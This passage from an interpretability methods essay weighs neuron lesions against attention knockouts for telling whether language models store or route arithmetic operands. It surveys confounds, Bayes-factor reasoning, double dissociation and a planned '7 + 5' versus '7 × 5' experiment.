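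The main benchmark score would not have revealed the problem. It measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer a set of neurons preserves, averaged over sets of different sizes. On addition, the two methods that were no better than chance at finding the known neurons scored 3.3 and 3.6, while integrated gradients scored 1.0. Large sets dominate this average. On a measure that gives more weight to small sets, integrated gradients led with 0.51 against 0.17 and 0.25. A method can therefore find a large set that works while ranking the crucial neurons no higher than many others.

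A ranking that misses a known neuron isn't always wrong. Feucht and colleagues searched one layer for neurons whose outputs pointed towards the answer, and neurons in other layers may matter as much. But zeroing the neurons they found severely impaired addition, so a good ranking should place them well above chance.

Selection seems less of a problem for attention heads. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient-based methods disagreed with theirs mainly about MLP blocks, not heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, their method ranked head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 highly, the same two heads that earlier studies found fetching the operands in Llama-3-8B.

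### Measures that miss the damage

A lesion may also do damage that the chosen measure doesn't detect. If the probability of "12" falls from 90% to 50%, accuracy doesn't change, because "12" is still the most likely answer. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. One neuron was tied to the singular words "this" and "that", and another to the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of many such words, but editing neurons in this way had only a limited effect on which word the model preferred.

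Averages can hide damage as well. In Balogh's study, zeroing the group of five neurons raised perplexity by only 0.2% overall, but it raised perplexity by 2.4% where the text was hard to predict and lowered it by 0.4% where the text was easy. Similarly, a lesion that lowered accuracy on sums with a carry and slightly raised it on the rest could leave average accuracy on addition almost unchanged.

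Measuring only the amount of damage can also make different lesions look alike. The feed-forward and attention lesions that Roll and colleagues compared did about equal damage overall, but their symptoms differed more clearly. Feed-forward lesions led to more stock phrases, unclear meaning and drifting off topic, while attention lesions caused relatively more trouble with fluency and word forms. In one case, after they zeroed the attention keys in an early layer, the model repeated "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

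To compare the patterns, the researchers listed how often each symptom occurred after each kind of damage and calculated the distance between the two lists. The distance was 3.7 percentage points overall and 8.1 when they zeroed entire matrices. The differences were modest (unclear meaning differed by only 2.2 points), but they persisted when the researchers matched cases by the total number of symptoms, used a different scoring model, or replaced the weights with averages instead of zeros.

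Within attention, damaging the query matrices had effects similar to damaging the key matrices; together, these determine where heads attend. The value and output matrices, which determine what heads move, also resembled each other in the effects of damage. The researchers consider this division into two pairs speculative, but one would expect it if losing an attention link and losing its content have different consequences.

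A model's wrong answers to a sum are the counterpart of a symptom profile. If a damaged model answers 7 + 5 with 7, the second operand may be missing. An answer of 2 suggests that the model subtracted, and 13 suggests an error in producing the result. All three would count the same in an accuracy score.

### Damage from abnormal activations

Lesions can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. They may create activations that no text would produce, and later layers can respond erratically because they weren't trained on such activations. How abnormal the activations are depends on what replaces the neuron's original output.

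An earlier example was a neuron that is active on all additions and slightly more active when the first operand is 7. Suppose its activation is 3.1 on "7 + 5 =", 3.0 on average and 2.9 on "3 + 5 =". On "7 + 5 =", zeroing the neuron changes its activation by 3.1, while substituting the average changes it by only 0.1 and resampling from "3 + 5 =" by only 0.2. If the answer changes only when the experimenter zeroes the neuron, the model depended on the neuron's steady output, as it would on a constant term, and the neuron may have contributed almost nothing to distinguishing one sum from another.

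Rushing and Nanda compared the three replacements on a real head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right prediction. The table shows how often the final normalisation amplified what remained after each replacement.

| What replaces the head's output | Tokens on which the rest is amplified |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| The head's average output | 98.75% |
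| The head's output on other text | 90.66% |

All three replacements disturbed the normalisation scale, zeroing most consistently. Zeroing another head in the same layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been promoting that token. No other component follows this head, so only the normalisation can have caused the rise. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation at its original scale. With resampling, the result also depends on which prompt supplies the new output. McGrath and colleagues used 15 source prompts for each lesion and still saw large differences between prompts.

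### General disruption

Some lesions impair a particular ability only because they impair everything. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily this can happen in its search for attention heads whose removal would make a model's stories resemble the speech of people with aphasia. Human experts had judged that many outputs from earlier methods were just scrambled, with loops, stray brackets and stock phrases.

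The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish scrambled output from healthy speech and several types of aphasia. It labelled 83.3% of unseen transcripts correctly. Their search removed heads one after another until the classifier detected the intended type of aphasia, then restored every head that wasn't needed. Across 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, this worked 38 times and produced scrambled output the other four times. A search that optimised the classifier's score more aggressively succeeded only 23 times, and 12 of its 19 failures were scrambled output.

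The same classifier guided the search and measured its success, which could make the method look better than it is. But experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

If researchers choose neurons only because deleting them makes sums fail, they may select neurons that the model needs for producing any sensible text. To rule this out, they can test whether the damaged model still copies numbers, recalls facts and completes ordinary sentences. They can also examine its wrong answers. An output of "13" for 7 + 5 shows that the model is still processing the prompt as arithmetic, whereas a string of brackets suggests that the deletion may have damaged much more than addition.

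### The dispute over knowledge neurons

A neuron can also have a specific effect on an answer without storing it, by controlling how strongly the model expresses information from elsewhere. This possibility is at the centre of a dispute over "knowledge neurons", a term that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022. Working with BERT, they argued that two to five neurons can hold a single fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. Niu and colleagues describe how Dai and colleagues scored each neuron. In simplified notation, the score is

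α = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

where w is the neuron's actual activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is x, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral moves γ from 0 to 1, so the activation rises from zero to its actual value. If only this neuron changes, the score works out as P(w) − P(0), the probability that the right answer would lose if the neuron were silent. When Dai and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell and other tokens were largely unaffected, as the stored account would predict.

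Balogh applied the same method to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. The top 20 neurons were much the same for every prompt. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers included cities, a planet and the symbol for gold. A neuron that stored one of these facts should not also rank in the top 20 for most of the others.

Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Removing an attention head lowered the probability by 1.4 points. Balogh concludes that attention had already brought in the answer, while the neurons controlled how strongly the model expressed it.

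For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already favoured "moon" before the last MLP. Many of the high-scoring neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and", so removing that push gives "moon" more of the probability. The push usually helps, since common words are often the right prediction. When Balogh zeroed the 20 readable neurons that handle hard-to-predict tokens, several of which also appeared on these lists, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 2.1%.

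The 8-point increase is odd because silencing a high-scoring neuron should lower the answer's probability, and silencing 20 of them should lower it further. Either the neurons behave differently together than they do one at a time, or the ranking included neurons that lower the answer's probability when active. In both cases, a high score shows that a neuron influences the answer, but not that it stores the answer.

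Balogh also tried to move facts by copying the top neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. This never transferred the first country's capital, though Balogh tested only five pairs.

The study is too narrow to settle the dispute. It covers the last of 12 layers in a 124-million-parameter model, using encyclopedia text, and the lesion was tested on only 20 prompts. No earlier layer had a comparable structure. Balogh also accepts Geva and colleagues' finding that MLPs in middle layers promote correct answers. The original claim concerned BERT, a bidirectional model, and Balogh leaves open whether its neurons store facts. Removing an attention head also had a small effect, which is weak evidence that attention supplied the facts.

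Niu and colleagues raise a different objection. They found that the scoring method locates grammatical patterns as readily as facts, and they tested whether changes to MLP weights behave like changes in knowledge. If an edit makes a model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". Edits made with ROME, a widely used method for changing facts in MLP weights, failed tests of this kind. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. This is a strong objection to calling the stored content "knowledge", but a weaker one to the stored account, which requires only that the weights hold some specific content, such as a pattern linking "Canada" and "capital" to "Ottawa".

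### Controls

Each of these faults has a control that can expose it. The table applies these controls to a lesion of neurons suspected of producing the answer to "7 + 5 =".

| Possible fault | Control | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Repeat the lesion with the final normalisation and all later outputs held at their original values | The logit of "12" falls further than before |
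| Redundant copies | Delete the suspected copies separately, then together | The joint damage far exceeds the sum of the separate effects |
| Content spread over many neurons | Enlarge the deleted set in steps, alongside random sets | Damage builds up gradually and exceeds that of the random sets |
| Wrong neurons | Choose neurons with a second method, and check both methods on neurons known to matter | The methods disagree, or one misses the known neurons |
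| Weak measure | Record the probabilities of right and wrong answers for each type of problem | Probabilities shift while average accuracy stays the same |
| Abnormal activations | Replace activations with averages and resampled values as well as zeros | Only zeros cause damage |
| General disruption | Test other abilities and read the wrong answers | Other abilities fail too, or the output is scrambled |
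| Control point | Test unrelated prompts, and copy the neurons' activations into another problem | The same neurons matter everywhere, or the copied activations carry nothing specific |

The most common control is to delete a random set of neurons, but matching the sets only by number can make the test too easy to pass. Neurons chosen for their large effect, like the 320 that Du and colleagues compared with 320 random ones, may also add larger vectors to the residual stream than most neurons do. If so, deleting them would disturb the stream more than deleting random neurons, regardless of what they stored. A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers with a combined output of about the same size.

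## How to weigh lesions against knockouts

Suppose an experimenter deletes the neurons suspected of holding the 7 in "7 + 5 =" (a lesion), and the model still answers 12. The experimenter then restores the neurons and blocks attention from the equals sign to the 7 (a knockout), and the model answers wrongly. The lesion result should count for much more in favour of the routing account than the knockout result, because the stored account also predicts the knockout result.

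### The likelihood ratio

To work out how much a result should count, one can estimate how probable it would be if one account were true and divide by how probable it would be if the other were. The quotient is the likelihood ratio, also called a Bayes factor. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, apply it to case studies in political science. In simplified notation, it is

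BF = p(E | H₁) / p(E | H₂)

where E is the evidence and H₁ and H₂ are the two hypotheses. A ratio of 1 favours neither. If the results are independent under each hypothesis, their ratios multiply.

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Result | Probability if the 7 is routed | Probability if the 7 is stored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the suspected neurons does no harm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
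| Blocking attention to the 7 ruins the answer | 0.95 | 0.8 | about 1.2 |
| Both | 0.855 | 0.24 | about 3.6 |

The 0.3 reflects the chance that a lesion misses the right neurons or leaves a spare copy intact. The 0.8 is high because stored content also has to travel to the equals sign, but it is below 0.95 because the content might get there through a link that the experimenter left open.

The odds after the experiment are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Someone who began with even odds should now give the routing account a probability of about 78%. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against it should still think it slightly less likely than not.

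If the experimenter tests the lesion method on models known to store particular content in neurons, and it almost always finds those neurons, the probability of a harmless lesion under storage might fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The lesion's ratio would then rise from 3 to 18 and the total to about 21, even though the original result is unchanged. In this example, checking the method strengthens the evidence far more than adding the knockout does.

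A harmful lesion would favour storage by 7 to 1 (0.7 to 0.1), and a harmless knockout would favour it by 4 to 1 (0.2 to 0.05), though both accounts make a harmless knockout unlikely. A knockout therefore helps to choose between the accounts mainly when it is harmless.

### Where the numbers come from

Small disagreements about these probabilities can compound quickly. López and colleagues give an example with twelve observations about why a democracy broke down. Nine of them, including a revealing memo, favour one explanation, and three favour its rival. One researcher treats each ordinary observation as five times as probable under the explanation it favours, and the memo as 50 times as probable. Taken together, the evidence is then 156,250 times as probable under the first explanation as under its rival. A colleague who uses 1.5 and 2 instead gets about 15.

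The stored account also covers many arrangements of neurons, and each gives a lesion result a different probability. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) points out, a simple likelihood ratio is not well defined for such a hypothesis. A Bayes factor handles this by averaging over the arrangements. Suppose a harmless lesion has probability 0.05 if a few neurons hold the 7 and 0.55 if thousands each hold a little of it. Weighting the two arrangements equally gives the 0.3 in the table.

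Validation tests showing that the method finds content held by a few neurons would barely change the 0.3, because the calculation already assumes that the method is good at this. To lower the figure to 0.05, the tests would also have to show that it finds thinly spread content.

López and colleagues recommend reporting a worst case alongside the average. The worst case uses the version of the rival hypothesis that best fits the evidence, here the thinly spread one, which lowers the total from 3.6 to about 1.9. For their own method, they accept a hypothesis only if the worst case is above 1 and the average is at least 20. The two original results would fall well short of that standard.

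Measuring these probabilities is better than guessing them, and Merin shows how. One test used prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which require Qwen2.5-7B to infer a country it never writes. At the city's last token, replacing the part of the activations that represented the country with another country's changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the prompt's last token, a simple readout could identify the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 on, but the same replacement had no effect. Replacing the whole vector there had no effect either, so the null result was correct.

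Similar checks exposed weak tests. In five small models, one form of the replacement detected a value known to be in use even when Merin made the signal very weak. Another form, which first removed anything resembling a copied input, detected the value in three of the five models at full strength and in none when the signal was weak. Failing to find a weak signal with the second form would therefore be almost no evidence that the signal is absent, because the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

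Merin also set thresholds for the results in advance. A value counted as used if replacing it changed the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random replacement did, with a confidence interval above zero. It counted as unused only if the upper end of that interval was below 2 points, and any other result counted as unclear.

Multiplying ratios is wrong when two results share a source of error. Suppose a method misses stored content 30% of the time because it cannot detect certain neurons, so repeating it misses them again. If the content is stored, the probability that two lesions are both harmless is then 0.3, not 0.09, and the combined ratio is at most 3 instead of 9. A second lesion adds more evidence when the experimenter selects the neurons by a different method.

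### What a double dissociation supports

A lesion that harms multiplication and spares addition may show only that multiplication is harder. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain damage. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second lesion with the opposite effect and called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) describes two well-known patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat a short list of digits but could not form new long-term memories. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory of the time, that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, could explain HM but not KF.

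Davies argues that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, and illustrates it with invented probabilities. If one system performs both tasks, the probability that two patients show a double dissociation is 0.001. If separate systems perform them, there is an even chance that both systems are spread throughout the brain, in which case the probability is also 0.001. Otherwise the systems are in different places, and the probability is 0.1 if the patients' lesions are in different places and zero if they are in the same place. When the lesion locations are unknown, the overall probability under separate systems is 0.0255, so the likelihood ratio in favor of separate systems is 25.5. Learning that the lesions are in different places raises the ratio to 50.5.

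Experimenters always know where they have lesioned a language model. They can also make both lesions in the same network and undo them, while neurologists comparing two patients have to assume that their brains were organised alike before the damage.

The main objections concern what else could produce the pattern. One is that a single system can produce it when the two lesions differ in severity. Suppose addition survives mild damage and then collapses, while multiplication declines steadily. These accuracies are invented:

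| Damage to one shared system | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 75% |
| Severe | 5% | 20% |

Addition does better than multiplication after mild damage and worse after severe damage, even though there is only one system. To rule out such cases, Davies follows the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in comparing the two lesions on each task. Addition must do better after one lesion and multiplication after the other. The results in the table fail this test because both tasks do worse after severe damage than after mild damage.

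*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared damage to comprehension with damage to production in a language model. It tried to control for severity by measuring how much each lesion changed the model's next-token probabilities overall. The researchers later withdrew an index of the difference between the two kinds of damage because its scale was arbitrary. Similarly, a fall of 20 percentage points on addition may not be equivalent to a fall of 20 points on multiplication. Shallice's comparison avoids this problem by comparing scores only within each task.

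Even a pattern that passes does not establish separate systems, because two tasks can use the same parts to different degrees. Davies describes a network that David Plaut built to simulate reading aloud, which used all its connections for both abstract and concrete words. Removing 20% of the connections that produced a first guess at a word's meaning severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words. Removing 70% of the connections that refined the guess impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

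Shallice also gives the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, but nobody would conclude that they have lost separate visual systems. Lesioning neurons that handle different ranges of numbers could mislead an experimenter in the same way. One lesion might impair sums near 150 and another sums near 300, even though both sets of neurons belong to the same adding process.

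Random damage can also produce the pattern. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 random lesions, each removing 1% of its connections. By a strict definition, 126 lesions impaired irregular verbs and spared regular ones, and one lesion did the opposite. An experimenter who searches thousands of sets of neurons might find such a pair by chance. Retesting on new problems would not rule out chance, because the lesions really do cause those impairments. The experimenter also needs to know how often random sets of the same size produce the pattern.

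*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules. Henson (2011) defends a more limited inference, that certain patterns of data are evidence against a single module if the measurements rise or fall consistently with the process they measure.

Choosing between storage and routing is harder still because attention heads can also show a double dissociation. In Yu and Ananiadou's Llama-7B results, removing head 22 in layer 17 hurt addition more than removing head 19 in layer 14 did, while removing head 19 hurt division more. These results pass Shallice's test even though both lesions are to attention.

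In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights that mattered especially for English, Chinese or French. They then measured how well the damaged models' activations predicted brain recordings of people listening to a story in their native language. Each lesion selectively weakened the predictions for the matching language. But the lesions removed weights from both attention and MLP blocks, so the results don't show whether the effect came from damage to storage in neurons or to transport by attention.

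The absence of a double dissociation also doesn't show that transport and calculation are one process. Suppose an attention head brings the 7 to neurons that add it, and the model relies on the same head to repeat the 7. Lesioning the neurons can prevent addition while leaving the model able to repeat the 7, but lesioning the head could not prevent repeating without also preventing addition. When one step supplies the input for another, there may be a dissociation in only one direction.

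### An order of tests

No single experiment separates the accounts, so the order of the experiments matters. We start with tests that show where to look and end with those that best distinguish the accounts.

1. Find the layers in which each input reaches the answer position. Block attention to one input at a time, first in single layers and then in wider ranges. Mamidanna and colleagues did this for all the inputs together when they located the transfer in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B.
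2. Delete neurons before and after the transfer, separately at each position. Neurons that prepare an operand should matter at its own position before the transfer, while neurons that combine operands should matter where the operands meet.
3. Check which problems fail. Vary each operand and the operator separately, and include tasks that involve no arithmetic.
4. Swap activations between problems with different operands and the same result, to separate components that carry operands from those that carry the result.
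5. Transplant activations between problems chosen so that ignoring the transplant, passing on a finished answer and combining the transplant with the original inputs would give three different answers.

He and Wu also test whether a channel is needed before testing what it carries. Transplants come last here because the experimenter must first know which layers and positions to transplant. But a harmless lesion doesn't justify skipping the transplant when there may be a spare route.

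The table gives the overall patterns to look for.

| Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|
| Deleting neurons removes one operand, one operator or one sum, and spares matched problems | Favours storage of that particular content |
| Validated lesions find no neurons that matter, while transplanted attention outputs produce the predicted combined answers | Favours routing |
| Transplanted attention outputs produce the combined answers, and deleting later neurons ruins the operation for all operands | Favours route-then-compute |
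| Knockouts ruin the answer, but lesions from an unvalidated method do nothing | Undecided |
| A lesion ruins unrelated tasks as well | Undecided, because the damage is too general |
| A transplant lowers the probability of the right answer without raising any predicted one | Undecided, because the transplant may only have done damage |

### A planned experiment: "7 + 5" against "7 × 5"

The prompts "7 + 5 =" and "7 × 5 =" differ only in the operator. Llama-3-8B would suit this comparison because researchers have already found several of the heads and neurons involved in its arithmetic. The experimenter should use only problems that the model answers correctly, and a multiplication sign that its tokenizer encodes as a single token.

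This pair also changes the answer, from 12 to 35. Two single digits never add up to more than 18, so in a test with only single-digit operands, a neuron that responds to results between 30 and 40 would look like a multiplication neuron. Adding "3 × 4 =" and "16 + 19 =", which also give 12 and 35, helps distinguish neurons that respond to the operator from those that respond to the result. The next table shows which problems should fail after a lesion, depending on what the deleted neurons contribute.

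| What the neurons contribute | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 16 + 19 = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operand 7 or 5 | Fails | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Addition | Fails | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Multiplication | Survives | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| The result 12 | Fails | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| The result 35 | Survives | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| The single fact 7 × 5 = 35 | Survives | Fails | Survives | Survives |
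| Something that all arithmetic needs | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

More problems of each kind are needed, since any one might fail by accident. Testing "7 + 2 =" and "9 + 5 =" would show whether the missing operand is the 7 or the 5.

The experimenter runs the knockouts first, blocking the equals sign from attending to the 7, the operator and the 5, one at a time. Another knockout stops the 5 from attending to the operator, and a final one blocks both of the operator's routes at once. If only the double block ruins the answer, information about the operator can reach the equals sign by either route. The tests should extend to at least layer 22, because some of the heads that Nikankin and colleagues needed for multiplication are in layers 17 to 22.

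The experimenter can also use these prompts to check their code. The 7 comes before the operator, so every activation at the 7 must be identical in "7 + 5 =" and "7 × 5 =". Swapping those activations between the prompts should change nothing.

To choose which neurons to lesion, the experimenter ranks them separately for addition and multiplication on half of the operand pairs, then tests them on the other half. The two lists will overlap, so the experimenter deletes three sets separately, which are the neurons only on the addition list, those only on the multiplication list, and those on both. If the lesion replaces activations with averages, the averages must be taken over both operators, because an average over one operator would still carry information about which operator was used.

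The controls are random sets with a similar total output, and tasks such as copying a number or completing a sentence. A lesion might harm only multiplication because multiplication is harder for the model, so the experimenter should look for a pair of lesions that passes Shallice's test.

Counting the neurons that the two lists share is not a reliable measure of separation. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) examines whether models use different parts for grammar and word form than for reasoning and knowledge. It compares circuits, small parts of a model that are enough for a task, across ten tasks in five models. Circuits for different grammar and word-form tasks did not overlap especially much, yet they performed each other's tasks better than they performed reasoning and knowledge tasks. The planned experiment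 should therefore also keep only the multiplication neurons and test whether the model can still add.

The fixed-result swap could use 3 × 8 and 4 × 6, which both equal 24. Moving only the first operand from 3 × 8 into 4 × 6 should change the answer to 18, while moving only the result should leave it at 24. For addition, moving the first operand from 4 + 8 into 7 + 5 should change the answer from 12 to 9.

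In the last step, the experimenter takes an attention output at the equals sign in "4 × 6 =" and inserts it into "7 + 5 =". If the insertion has no effect, the answer stays at 12. If the output carries the finished result, the answer becomes 24. If it carries only the operator, the model should multiply its original operands and answer 35. Moving only one operand would give 9 or 13, and moving both would give 10. Moving the operator with one operand would give 20 or 42. Because these answers all differ, the experimenter can tell the cases apart.

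An output transplanted from "4 + 6 =" is a control because it carries the same operands without multiplication, so it should not produce 35. Random changes of the same size are another control. Quirke requires a transplant to change which answer is more probable, since a small rise in one answer's probability does not show that an operation has moved.

If 35 becomes the top answer far more often than in the controls, the transplanted output carried the operator in a form the model could use with new operands. If deleting the multiplication neurons also ruins multiplication for all operands, the two results together favour route-then-compute. An answer of 24 could mean that the output carried either the result or the operator and both operands. A transplant in an earlier layer would help to distinguish these two cases.

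If the answer stays at 12, information about the operator may have arrived through other heads, or at the 5 instead of the equals sign. The experimenter can check these possibilities by transplanting the outputs of several heads together and by repeating the test at the 5. Wrong answers with no clear pattern would suggest that the transplant damaged the computation.

### Is the choice a false one?

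One objection is that the comparison is misconceived because storage and routing can occur together. Neurons can add information to a 7 at its own position, attention can move the result, and other neurons can use it to calculate the answer. An experimenter who compares only a pure storage account with a pure routing account may accept whichever is less wrong.

A likelihood ratio shows which of two hypotheses better predicts the results, but both can be wrong, as the invented probabilities from earlier show. Suppose that deleting neurons at the equals sign ruins addition, and that blocking attention to the 7 does too. The joint probability of these results is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 under storage and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 under routing, so they favor storage by about 6 to 1. But route-then-compute predicts both results. If it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, their joint probability is about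 0.86, higher than under storage or routing alone.

The objection is right about the model as a whole, but it is weaker when the experimenter tests each operand, the operator and the result separately. Attention could move an operand, for example, while neurons store the procedure for adding it. For the first operand, the experimenter can test whether deleting any neurons makes the model lose a 7 but keep a 9. For the operator, they can test whether inserting an activation from one problem into another changes the operation the model performs on the second problem's numbers. For the result, they can look for the neurons or heads that first produce it.

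Some evidence suggests that these questions can have different answers. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They paired word problems that differed by one operation and gave both the same worked solution, without the extra step. They then copied the activation at the end of that solution from the shorter problem into the longer one. By layer 36, this had most of its full effect in making the model ready to give a final answer, as if no step were missing. At the position just before the final answer, the operands became readable only at layer 40. In this model, the plan for which operations to perform apparently forms before the numbers are added to it.

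The answer may differ even between the two operands. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that in GPT-NeoX-20B, attention may deliver one operand explicitly, as the input to a function, while the other is present only implicitly and gradually becomes the result. Averaging over both operands would hide this difference.

Storage and attention can overlap even for a single operand, because early neurons may supply part of the vector that attention moves. An experimenter can delete those neurons and measure how much of the operand's effect disappears, and whether the loss is specific to that number. If the deletion removes 20% of the effect of a 7 and doesn't change the effect of a 9, the model stores something specific to the 7, but most of what attention delivers comes from elsewhere.
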